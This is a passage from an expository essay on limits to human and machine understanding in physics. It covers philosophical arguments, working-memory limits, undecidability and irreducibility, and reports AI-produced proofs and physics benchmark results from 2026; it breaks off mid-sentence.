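Because the aids can be combined, the number of things to try grows quickly. Ten aids allow 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, twenty allow more than a million, and people keep inventing new aids. When one approach stalls, people can try another combination, though it may take more resources, and there is no definite point at which they have tried everything. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect a soft limit, and they compare the end of inquiry to getting bogged down in a swamp rather than slamming into a wall.

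But having many possible combinations does not ensure that one will work. Lenses can be combined in endless ways, but no arrangement makes a sound audible. The aids listed above all deliver their results as words, symbols or pictures, so they would fail on an idea that fits none of those forms. Boudry and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out an abrupt end to inquiry.

Teamwork is also limited because somebody still has to combine what different people know. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help these patients.

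Computers can sometimes find what people fail to imagine by trying every possibility. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram wanted the simplest single axiom from which all of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", would follow. The simplest one then known used nine operations. Wolfram recounts in *Can AI Solve Science?* that in 2000 he had a computer search the possibilities and found an axiom with six, which he is sure he could never have constructed himself. McGinn's argument for closure depends on how people form concepts, but a search like this doesn't require anyone to form the right concept first.

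But exhaustive search works only for short answers. As in Barrow's card puzzle, the number of possibilities soon outgrows any computer.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim. He is a pioneer of quantum computing, and Barnum (2012), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of Deutsch's 2011 book of the same name, calls his work on it a major and lasting contribution. In the book Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained at all. One can reconstruct the argument in four steps:

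1. Anything that happens in nature, including the thinking of any other mind, can be computed.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper is a universal computer.
4. So whatever another mind can explain, a person can come to understand, using machines to make up for any lack of speed or memory.

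The first step is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that no physical system can compute anything that an ordinary computer could not. The evidence for it is good. Fox (2024) gives the reasoning in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. A future theory of quantum gravity might overturn the thesis, but nothing so far suggests that it will.

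The second step is secure because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that universal machines exist. In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch says it follows that aliens might have computers that are faster or have more memory than ours, but not ones that are better in any other way. The third step is also sound if we ignore mistakes and death, because Turing modeled his machine on a clerk following written rules.

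The fourth step is the problem, because even a very simple machine can be a universal computer. In 2007 Alex Smith, a student, proved that a machine Wolfram had found is universal, although it has only two internal states and three symbols. If universality were enough for understanding, this machine could understand quantum theory, and nobody thinks it can.

Deutsch distinguishes between computing and explaining. In one of his examples, someone arranges dominoes to compute whether a number is prime, and one domino never falls. A person who followed every collision could predict this and still not know the explanation, which is that the number is prime. So he needs a further claim, that people are universal in explaining as well as in computing.

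Deutsch argues for that claim by considering two ways another mind might surpass ours. If it surpasses ours only in speed and memory, computers can close the gap. If it surpasses ours in some other way, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. But a law could be explicable to one kind of mind and not to another without being supernatural. Deutsch would answer that there is only one kind of explaining mind, but that is the point in dispute. He also grants in the interview that nobody understands how people create knowledge. Turing could prove a theorem about computation because he had defined it exactly, and no one has yet defined explanation that precisely.

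Horgan objects to Deutsch on other grounds in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He argues that natural selection did not design us to understand black holes. This is Pinker's argument, and it has the same weakness, since people do understand a good deal about black holes.

### The replies of Rees and Carroll

Rees accepts that any process is computable in principle, but in the essay available from Confluence he replies to Deutsch that computing something is different from having insight into it. His example is the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number *c* belongs to the set, one starts from 0 and repeatedly squares the result and adds *c*. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between 0 and −1 and never grow, so −1 belongs. If *c* is 1, they are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 does not. Complex numbers correspond to points on a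 plane, and those that belong to the set form an endlessly intricate shape. A small computer can draw it, but no one given only the rule could visualize it as they visualize a circle.

The Mandelbrot set supports Rees's distinction, but it is a poor example of a truth that humans cannot reach. In the early 1980s Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the whole set is connected, including its finest filaments. Mathematicians can therefore establish deep facts about the shape even though they cannot picture all of it and lack an imaginative understanding of it. Rees's more direct worry about physics is that the geometry of space and time at the smallest scale may involve mathematics too hard for any physicist.

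Sean Carroll suggested in an interview that there is a threshold in abstraction. Once a creature can hold symbolic structures in its brain and manipulate them by rules, as people can but cats cannot, there may be no further limit on what it can understand, though there are many limits on what it can calculate. He pointed out that Edward Witten can prove a theorem about a 100-dimensional space without picturing it. Carroll called his suggestion a rough feeling and "not very educated".

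His idea is more modest than Deutsch's and easier to believe, since mathematics does seem to work like this. But it leaves open how large a structure a brain can hold, so a brain that has passed the threshold for using symbols might still be unable to hold some important structures.

### What "in principle" hides

The largest supercomputers carry out about 10^18 steps a second. A person following one second of that work at one step a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

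Teamwork helps less than one might hope. Even if eight billion people divided the steps perfectly and never slept, they would need four years. One person working 80,000 hours over a career would cover about 0.3 billionths of a second.

Deutsch does not expect anyone to do this, because the machine can do the steps. The person then sees only the result or a summary of how the machine reached it. Whether they understand the result depends on whether there is a summary short enough to follow that still explains it, and universality does not guarantee that there is one.

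Memory probably limits understanding more than speed does. Someone who thinks slowly can still reach the same conclusion later, but to understand how several things depend on one another, a person has to hold them all in mind at once.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Psychologists have measured this capacity. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives George Miller's classic estimate that working memory holds seven items, plus or minus two, and a later revision to four chunks, plus or minus one. A chunk is a group of items that someone treats as one. For example, the digits 911007 make two chunks instead of six for people who know the American emergency number and James Bond. Without rehearsal, the contents of working memory last about 15 to 20 seconds.

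The limit also depends on the material:

| Material | Number people can hold |
|---|---|
| Digits | about 8 |
| Concrete words | about 6 |
| Colors | 4 to 5 |
| Shaded cubes | 1 to 2 |

These figures come from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. When experimenters prevent people from silently repeating the items, the number drops to about three chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports the same number whether a chunk is a single word or a well-learned pair. The limit also affects learning. In *Working Memory Constrains Long-Term Memory in Children and Adults*, people who had to hold more items at once remembered fewer of them later.

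The experiment most relevant to science is reported in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford and colleagues. They asked 30 academics to complete descriptions of bar graphs showing how several variables interact. In a three-way interaction, the effect of a drug might depend on the patient's age, and the strength of that dependence might vary with diet. The participants could not easily split such a problem into parts, because the effect of each variable depends on the others. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and one comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). With five variables, they did no better than chance.

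Physicists nevertheless work with theories that have far more than four variables, partly by using better notation. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electromagnetism had 20 equations in 20 unknowns. Two decades later, Oliver Heaviside rewrote its core as four equations by treating the three components of a field as a single object. Students with no more working memory than Maxwell's contemporaries now learn in a few weeks what those contemporaries struggled with, which is good evidence for the extension argument.

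Heaviside's notation worked because the components of a field belong together. If 20 yes-or-no variables determined an outcome with no pattern, the only complete description would be a table with 2^20 (about a million) entries, which no notation could shorten. A larger mind would have more room for the table, but it wouldn't find anything to understand in it either.

A law could fall between these cases if it were compact enough for some mind to grasp as a whole but too interlocked for a person to divide into chunks. Having more memory would then be enough to let a mind understand a law that people could not. Nobody knows whether nature has such laws. The laws physicists have found so far do break into chunks, but those are also the laws people were most likely to find.

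### Wolpert's doubt about mathematics itself

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects that our notation is part of what limits our understanding. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he observes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as the five-symbol string "1 + 1 = 2". Human language has the same form, and people developed it for purposes such as talking around a campfire. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this form could capture all of physical reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might be as impressed by how much they can describe as we are by mathematics.

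Wolpert is similarly skeptical about the successes of mathematics. Category theory describes almost every field of mathematics in terms of objects and arrows between them. Many mathematicians find this unity beautiful, but Wolpert suggests that the fields may look alike because they all come from the same limited human minds. He also doubts that tools remove the limit. They have greatly enlarged the abilities people started with, but he is not sure that they have ever supplied a completely new one. If they have not, Boudry and colleagues are counting combinations of things that all have this same limitation.

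Finite strings can describe some infinite objects. A short formula defines the infinitely many digits of π, and logicians have studied sentences of infinite length. Wolpert replies that the logicians' papers are themselves finite and only refer to the infinite objects. There are also more real numbers than finite strings, so most real numbers have no individual description. This gap seems harmless for physics. If a constant of nature were such a number, physicists could still measure as many digits as their instruments allowed, which is all they do with most constants now.

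His broader suggestion is difficult to refute, because any example we could describe would count against it. He proposes several tests, including building a computer that exceeds Turing's limits, learning to communicate with whales or aliens, and asking any more capable descendants or artificial intelligences that come after us. Asking is the simplest, but we might be unable to tell whether an answer in words was insight or nonsense.

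A prediction would be a better test. Wolpert mentions that things we regard as random might not be random to a mind with greater abilities. According to quantum theory, nobody can know in advance which radioactive atoms will decay within one half-life, the time in which each has an even chance of decaying. Someone who guessed for 100 atoms would get about 50 right, and would get 70 or more right about once in 25,000 attempts. If a machine kept getting 70 right, it would have access to something that our best theory leaves out, even if it couldn't explain this to us. A score of 50 would not settle Wolpert's question.

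### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Even a mind very different from ours would face some limits. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a better machine can do a calculation with fewer resources but cannot compute anything that is uncomputable for us. The basic example, from Turing, is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt.

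This limit also applies in physics. A material has a spectral gap if raising it from its lowest-energy state takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the sample, and is gapless if arbitrarily small amounts are enough. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can take the rules by which neighboring particles on a flat grid interact and always determine whether the material has a gap.

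Their proof turns a question about programs into a question about materials:

1. They design interactions for which the state of least energy contains a record of a computer running a chosen program.
2. A pattern of tiles that never repeats divides the grid into squares of many sizes. Each square holds a copy of the computer, and larger squares give it room to run for longer.
3. Every copy that halts adds a little energy. If the program halts, the number of squares large enough for this grows with the area of the grid, and the added energy produces a gap. If the program never halts, the material is gapless.
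4. An algorithm that could always detect a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A material of this kind might appear gapless at every size anyone simulates, then develop a gap at some larger size that no general method can calculate. Cubitt and colleagues also showed that, for any consistent set of axioms a program can list, the axioms neither prove nor disprove that certain materials have a gap.

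These materials are highly artificial. Their particles have an enormous number of possible states, and the theorem concerns grids of unlimited size. Later work has removed some of the restrictions. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends the result to interactions that are the same in each direction. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a gap defined for the infinite material itself, which excludes edge effects.

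Xu and colleagues also found an algorithm that produces upper bounds as close to the true gap as one likes, though in general nobody can tell how close a given bound is. They applied it to the kagome antiferromagnet, a model of magnetic atoms in a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Simulations in 2011 indicated that it has a gap, and others in 2017 suggested that it does not. Using the algorithm, they showed that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbors. That leaves the dispute open, but the theorem does not rule out settling it with a proof about this particular model, because it only excludes a single method that works for all materials.

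### Answers that cost too much

Every real sample is finite, so some calculation will always give the answer, but it may take too long to run. Suppose a material contains magnetic atoms that can each point up or down, and some pairs have less energy when they point the same way while others have less when they point opposite ways. A machine that tests 10^18 arrangements a second would need 40,000 years to find the lowest-energy arrangement of 100 atoms by checking them all, and about 5 × 10^34 years for 200 atoms. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more atoms in the same time.

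Clever methods do far better in many cases, and an approximate answer is often enough for physicists. But most computer scientists think that no method avoids exponential growth in the hardest cases. Quantum computers avoid it for some problems, such as factoring large numbers. Non-human discoverers could therefore calculate much more than people can and still be unable to solve most large problems of this kind.

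Wolfram argues that a similar obstacle appears even in very simple systems. His best-known example is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbor was 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor was 1. Starting from a single 1, with 0s on both sides, the first rows are:

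```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random as it continues. Wolfram holds that in systems like this, finding out what happens after a million steps generally takes as much work as running them. He calls this computational irreducibility. The idea rests on a principle he proposed but has not proved, that most systems with complicated behavior perform equally sophisticated computations.

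Some features of an irreducible system can still be easy to predict. From row 2 onward, every row of rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0. The first two 1s always produce two more 1s at the start of the next row, and the cell after them is always 0. Anyone can therefore name the first three cells of the millionth row without calculating the rest. Wolfram calls such features pockets of reducibility and thinks science consists largely of finding them.

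Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples to predict the second half of a pattern from the first. It predicted simple behavior well but got the complicated parts only roughly right. This is weak evidence for irreducibility, since the network was small by current standards and may have missed shortcuts that exist. Wolfram's argument does not depend on this result, and he notes that an AI could always predict the pattern by running the rule.

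### Finding a law and predicting what it does

Wolfram concludes that AI will never completely "solve science". That may be true of science as a whole, but irreducibility mainly makes it hard to work out the consequences of a law. The five rows above contain all eight possible combinations of three neighboring cells and what each one produces. Someone who had never heard of rule 30 could recover the entire law from them, even if predicting the middle cell of the millionth row took a supercomputer. In the spectral gap theorem, too, the basic law is already known.

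These limits affect the search for laws when physicists need a prediction to test a candidate. They had written down the present theory of the strong force by 1973, but it took until 2008 for a group to calculate the proton's mass from it to within a few percent. Experimenters could still test the theory decades earlier because the force becomes weak in violent collisions, which makes the calculations manageable. No one could confirm a correct theory if all its consequences were too hard to calculate, so such a theory would lie outside accessible physics.

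Recovering a law is also much harder when the data are blurred. If observers of rule 30 could see only the average of each block of a million cells, many rules might fit what they saw. Better reasoning would help them choose which measurements to make, but it could not restore information their instruments had lost.

In the 1960s mathematicians proved that no algorithm can find, for every set of data, the shortest program that reproduces it. So neither a person nor a machine has a general way to confirm that a law is the simplest one that fits. Physicists have managed without that assurance so far. They used Newton's law of gravity for more than two centuries without having to prove that no simpler law would have worked as well.

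## What machine discoveries show so far

Long stalls are easier to interpret in mathematics than in physics, because proving a theorem doesn't require experimental data. When mathematicians fail to find a proof for decades, there may be no proof, there may be one that people are unable to find, or they may not have found it yet. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several problems that people had failed to solve for a generation or more, and these cases give some evidence about which explanation was right.

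### Unique Games and Navier–Stokes

The computer scientist Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles like one in which every guest at a party must wear one of *k* colors, and each rule links two guests so that one guest's color fixes the other's. If Ann wears red, Bob must wear blue; if she wears blue, he must wear green, and so on. When all the rules can be obeyed at once, finding a solution is easy. One picks a color for Ann, follows the rules from guest to guest, and starts again with another color if this leads to a contradiction. But when only 99 percent of the rules can be obeyed, this method fails because nobody knows which rules to ignore.

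Khot conjectured that for any small fraction ε, some number of colors makes it NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some choice of colors obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no choice obeys more than ε of them. If ε is 1 percent, these thresholds are 99 percent and 1 percent. A task is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think no efficient algorithm exists for such tasks.

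One of the conjecture's many consequences concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Physicists face the same problem when they look for the lowest-energy arrangement of magnetic atoms that all prefer to point the opposite way from their neighbors. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number of links. If Khot was right, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

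OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, together with 371 other results. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that many of his colleagues had doubted the conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that OpenAI's proof depends on a strange new code, built recursively and quite different from the codes she knew, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

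Human experts were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumors of the AI proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on September 11. While the rumors spread, three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an initially smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as roughly 90 years old. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

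On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that singularities can occur. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, found the proof in about 88 hours. They ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that Lean could check.

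The proof is about the equations and does not mean that water can flow infinitely fast. A real fluid is made of molecules, and the equations stop being accurate before anything becomes infinite. OpenAI's agents found a consequence of a 19th-century law, not a new law.

People had also come close to this result, though with a lot of help from AI. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) describes the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on related problems and made a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster has raised questions about how much OpenAI's team knew of his and Alpöge's work.

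### What had held people up

Two more results followed in late November. The first concerns the permanent, which, like the determinant, is a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later that day (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Both proofs show that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, well above this proven minimum.

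The other result is about multiplying two *n* × *n* tables. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and researchers lowered the exponent further over the following decades. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2.

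| Problem | Open since | What AI proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a smooth flow always stay smooth? | about the 1930s | No |
| What is the exponent for multiplying tables? | late 1960s | 9/4 |
| Is the permanent harder to compute than the determinant? | late 1970s | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | 2002 | Yes |

None of the four stalls was due to a lack of accessible truths. By 2025, people had tried and failed for 90 years to settle the Navier–Stokes question, but it has since been settled. Long human failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is out of reach for every discoverer.

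It is harder to tell whether these problems were out of reach for people. The near misses suggest that they were not, and so does the amount of work involved. If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. A department of 44 mathematicians would need ten years to match that, and no department has ever spent a decade on this one question. The comparison is rough, because agents read and write much faster than people. The stall may have been a soft limit that a large, concentrated effort could overcome. But a machine finding a proof doesn't show that people could have found it with more time.

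The problems in the table are also a selected sample, because they were included only if AI solved them. Calculating a success rate from OpenAI's 372 results would require knowing how many problems its agents failed to solve. More is known about the number of problems attempted in the September run. OpenAI says, in an account quoted by Willison, that it tried its model on all six open Millennium problems, and it announced a solution to one.

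That score soon looked too low. By the end of November, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and half of another Millennium problem. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a formal proof of the hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines. A machine's failure in September was therefore no better a guide to what is possible than a human's.

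Selection also affects the kind of problem that AI solves. Many of its successes answer questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are studying what makes those questions special. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved on it. The question is deep, but anyone can understand it, and it is clear what would count as an answer.

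An agent can use Lean to check within minutes whether an attempted proof works, so it can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that succeeds. Physical theories can't be checked this way, because a theory can be free of mathematical errors and still be false. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is consistent but gives the wrong orbit for Mercury. Only observations can show that such a theory is false, and computation can't produce them.

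### Calculations in theoretical physics

AI's progress in physics has been fastest where answers are easy to check. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* tested models on 57 problems in particle theory and cosmology, and the models failed most of the research-level ones.

About a year later Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a model a problem that he had solved but never published. Kagan-Kans reports that the model got the answer wrong but did well enough that Raju wanted to repeat the experiment properly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that he and his collaborators built. They asked specialists for the hardest problems in their areas, on condition that each problem was relevant to current research and had a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors sent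 results from their notes. More often, contributors changed a problem from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

The 50 problems range from fluid flow to cosmology. A leading specialist could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighboring fields would need much longer. One problem asks for the Page time of a black hole in a model universe, which is roughly when its radiation begins to carry out information about what fell in. The contributor based the problem on a similar case in a published paper, changing the number of dimensions from five to four. Solving it requires finding the paper, adapting its equations and writing a program that handles the points where they become singular. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

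Chandra and colleagues gave each problem to five AI agents as a single prompt, with access to the internet and programming tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models whose weights anyone can download solved 27 and 21. Astra's run cost $116 in total, about $2.30 per problem.

At first Astra appeared to score nearly 90 percent. When the organizers showed the model the human answers and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The contributors checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them. Astra's answer was right in every disputed case.

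A single run of 50 problems leaves some uncertainty, since an agent with a true success rate of only 89 percent would occasionally score 49. Some contributors had used AI to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers had leaked. Neither issue changes the main finding much.

Humans specialize in response to the burden of knowledge that Jones described, but specialization hardly seems to constrain Astra. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and Astra handled almost all of them. It still solved 46 without internet access, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature.

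The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This is closer to finding a law than to working out what a law implies. Chandra and colleagues compare it to the position of a researcher who must uncover the physics behind slightly imprecise data. But one failure is weak evidence, especially as the solution relied partly on a play on the wording of the question.

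### Correcting the tests

Older tests made AI look much worse at physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, examine six widely used sets of problems. The experts corrected wrong reference answers, repaired or removed faulty questions, and then graded the models again. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra, on the three sets that specialists had written:

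| Set of problems | Score before | Score after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt (research-style challenges) | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

Across all six sets, the experts examined 308 apparent mistakes. They blamed 194 on faulty questions or reference answers, 95 on the grading and only 19 on the models. In one case the correct tension in a rope was √6*P*/18 and the model answered *P*/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the grading program scored the model's answer as zero.

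Removing so many questions might have made the tests easier, so the scores before and after are not strictly comparable. For CritPt, however, Ansari and colleagues graded the model on 56 of the original challenges before changing any wording, using reference answers that their own experts had derived. The model already scored 82.6 percent, so most of the improvement on that set came from better reference answers and grading.

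The genuine mistakes show that the models don't always check whether a result applies. In all four of its attempts at a problem about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6 Sol used a rule about the center of mass to work out where the fragments would land. The rule describes all the fragments at one moment, but they can hit the ground at different times.

Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Similar agents had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but in physics they made considerably less progress and fully solved none of the problems. This result is more relevant to the future of discovery than the corrected scores are, but it dates from September, and OpenAI and others have since improved the models behind the agents.

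Chandra and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. A physicist first builds a theory, then finds a good question to ask about it, then turns the question into a definite calculation. Only the calculation has a checkable answer, and all 50 of their problems began at that stage. In their experience, agents are bad at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting, and when asked to invent new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they have no measurements to support these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

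Physicists have meanwhile found many uses for the skills agents do have. Edward Witten credits Opus in recent papers, according to Kagan-Kans, and the theorist Juan Maldacena uses AI for calculations that used to be too long. Andreas Karch, who had contributed one of the subtly wrong answers to TheoPhysEval, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. But Chandra and colleagues surveyed the field in October and found that agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

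### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

The nearest thing to such a breakthrough came on October 26, when OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that the quantum version of pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and it turned out to describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. The pure version leaves out matter and contains only the carriers of a force, such as gluons, which carry the strong force.

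A theory exists, in this sense, if it has an exact mathematical definition free of contradictions. Physicists normally use approximations. They may replace space-time with a grid of points and repeat a calculation with finer and finer spacing. If the answers approach definite limits as the spacing shrinks to zero, and those limits meet the basic requirements of quantum mechanics and relativity, the theory exists. Mathematicians had shown this for simpler theories, but not for Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions.

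Most physicists expected it to be true because, in practice, the answers from finer grids settle down and predictions based on the theory agree with experiments. They also had a theoretical reason. In 1973 David Gross and others discovered that the strong force becomes weaker at shorter distances, so each refinement of the grid should make less difference than the last.

The problem stayed open for a long time even though hardly anyone doubted the answer. 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, points out that few people worked on it. Most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the problem seemed too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. AI has made such problems more attractive, because nobody has to spend a decade becoming the right kind of expert. The long delay is poor evidence of a limit on human understanding,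 since so few people had tried to solve the problem.

OpenAI gave its proof to Gross, who assembled a committee of five to examine it. Lean had already checked the steps. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and their colleagues explain that the harder question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof builds on.

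Even in mathematics, then, a computer check settles only part of the matter. Someone with expertise in both subjects has to decide whether the formal definitions match what physicists mean by the words. The five committee members needed about a month to do this. If machines produce hundreds of such results, this checking could become a bottleneck long before the supply of theorems runs out.

The proof gives experimenters nothing new to measure, and it removes a possible clue to deeper physics. If the theory had turned out not to exist, physicists would have known that their account of the strong force must fail at some very short distance, where another law must apply. Many suspect that this is true of electromagnetism on its own. Pure Yang–Mills theory doesn't need another law to be consistent, although a deeper one may still exist.

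OpenAI's work also covers the theory of the strong force with quarks and possible completions of the Standard Model, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. On November 25 the committee released the rest of the material it had received and marked it as unassessed.

### The mass gap

The existence proof is half of a Millennium problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that any disturbance of empty space must have at least some fixed amount of energy greater than zero. A particle of mass *m* has a minimum energy of *mc*², so in a theory with a gap, even the lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

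This is surprising because gluons, which carry the strong force, have no mass in the original equations. Photons, which carry electromagnetism, are also massless, and that force reaches across the universe. If gluons behaved the same way, the strong force would have a long range too. Instead, they seem always to bind together into heavier objects, and the force fades within a tiny distance. In computer simulations, the lightest object made purely of gluons has a mass of about 1.7 GeV, nearly twice that of a proton.

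The same process accounts for most of the mass around us. The masses of the quarks in a proton add up to only about 1 percent of the proton's mass. The rest comes from the motion of quarks and gluons and the energy of their interaction, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian guide to the result. A proof of the mass gap would show that massless carriers can produce massive particles as an exact consequence of the theory, not only in approximate calculations.

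The theorem of Cubitt and colleagues about gaps in materials does not rule out a proof of the mass gap, because it excludes only a general method. The mass gap would be a consequence of a law that physicists have known for half a century, so a machine that proved it would greatly improve their understanding of that law but would not discover a new one.

### Quantum gravity

The search for a quantum theory of gravity is a harder test because the law itself is unknown. AI can already work within some of the proposed theories. TheoPhysEval includes five problems on holography and entanglement, a field that studies gravity by translating it into a quantum theory without gravity. One of them is the black hole problem described above, which is set in anti-de Sitter space. This space curves in the opposite way from our expanding universe, but physicists use it because it makes the calculations manageable.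 Getting the Page time right shows that an agent understands the model, but it doesn't show that the model describes any black hole in nature.

Another AI result may be relevant to black holes in our universe. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could perform every operation on quantum bits efficiently if it could consult a suitable black box that answers only yes-or-no questions. One of the proofs that OpenAI released in October shows that it could, although most experts had expected the answer to be no.

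The link to gravity comes from Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes slowly radiate. Many theorists believe this radiation contains information about everything that fell in, but that the information is so scrambled that decoding it would take an impossibly long time. Aaronson thinks the new theorem could have implications for this problem if there were an efficient way to build the black box, which the proof does not provide.

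No experiment can settle such questions at present. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the early universe is more than 40 million times as hot and would drown out the black hole's own radiation. The theorem is about computation and holds whichever theory of gravity is correct, so it doesn't help in choosing between the candidates.

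### Why scarce data limits machines too

A better reasoner can't extract a distinction that the data do not contain. Suppose two theories, *A* and *B*, compete to explain the data *D*. The rule for updating one's confidence in them is

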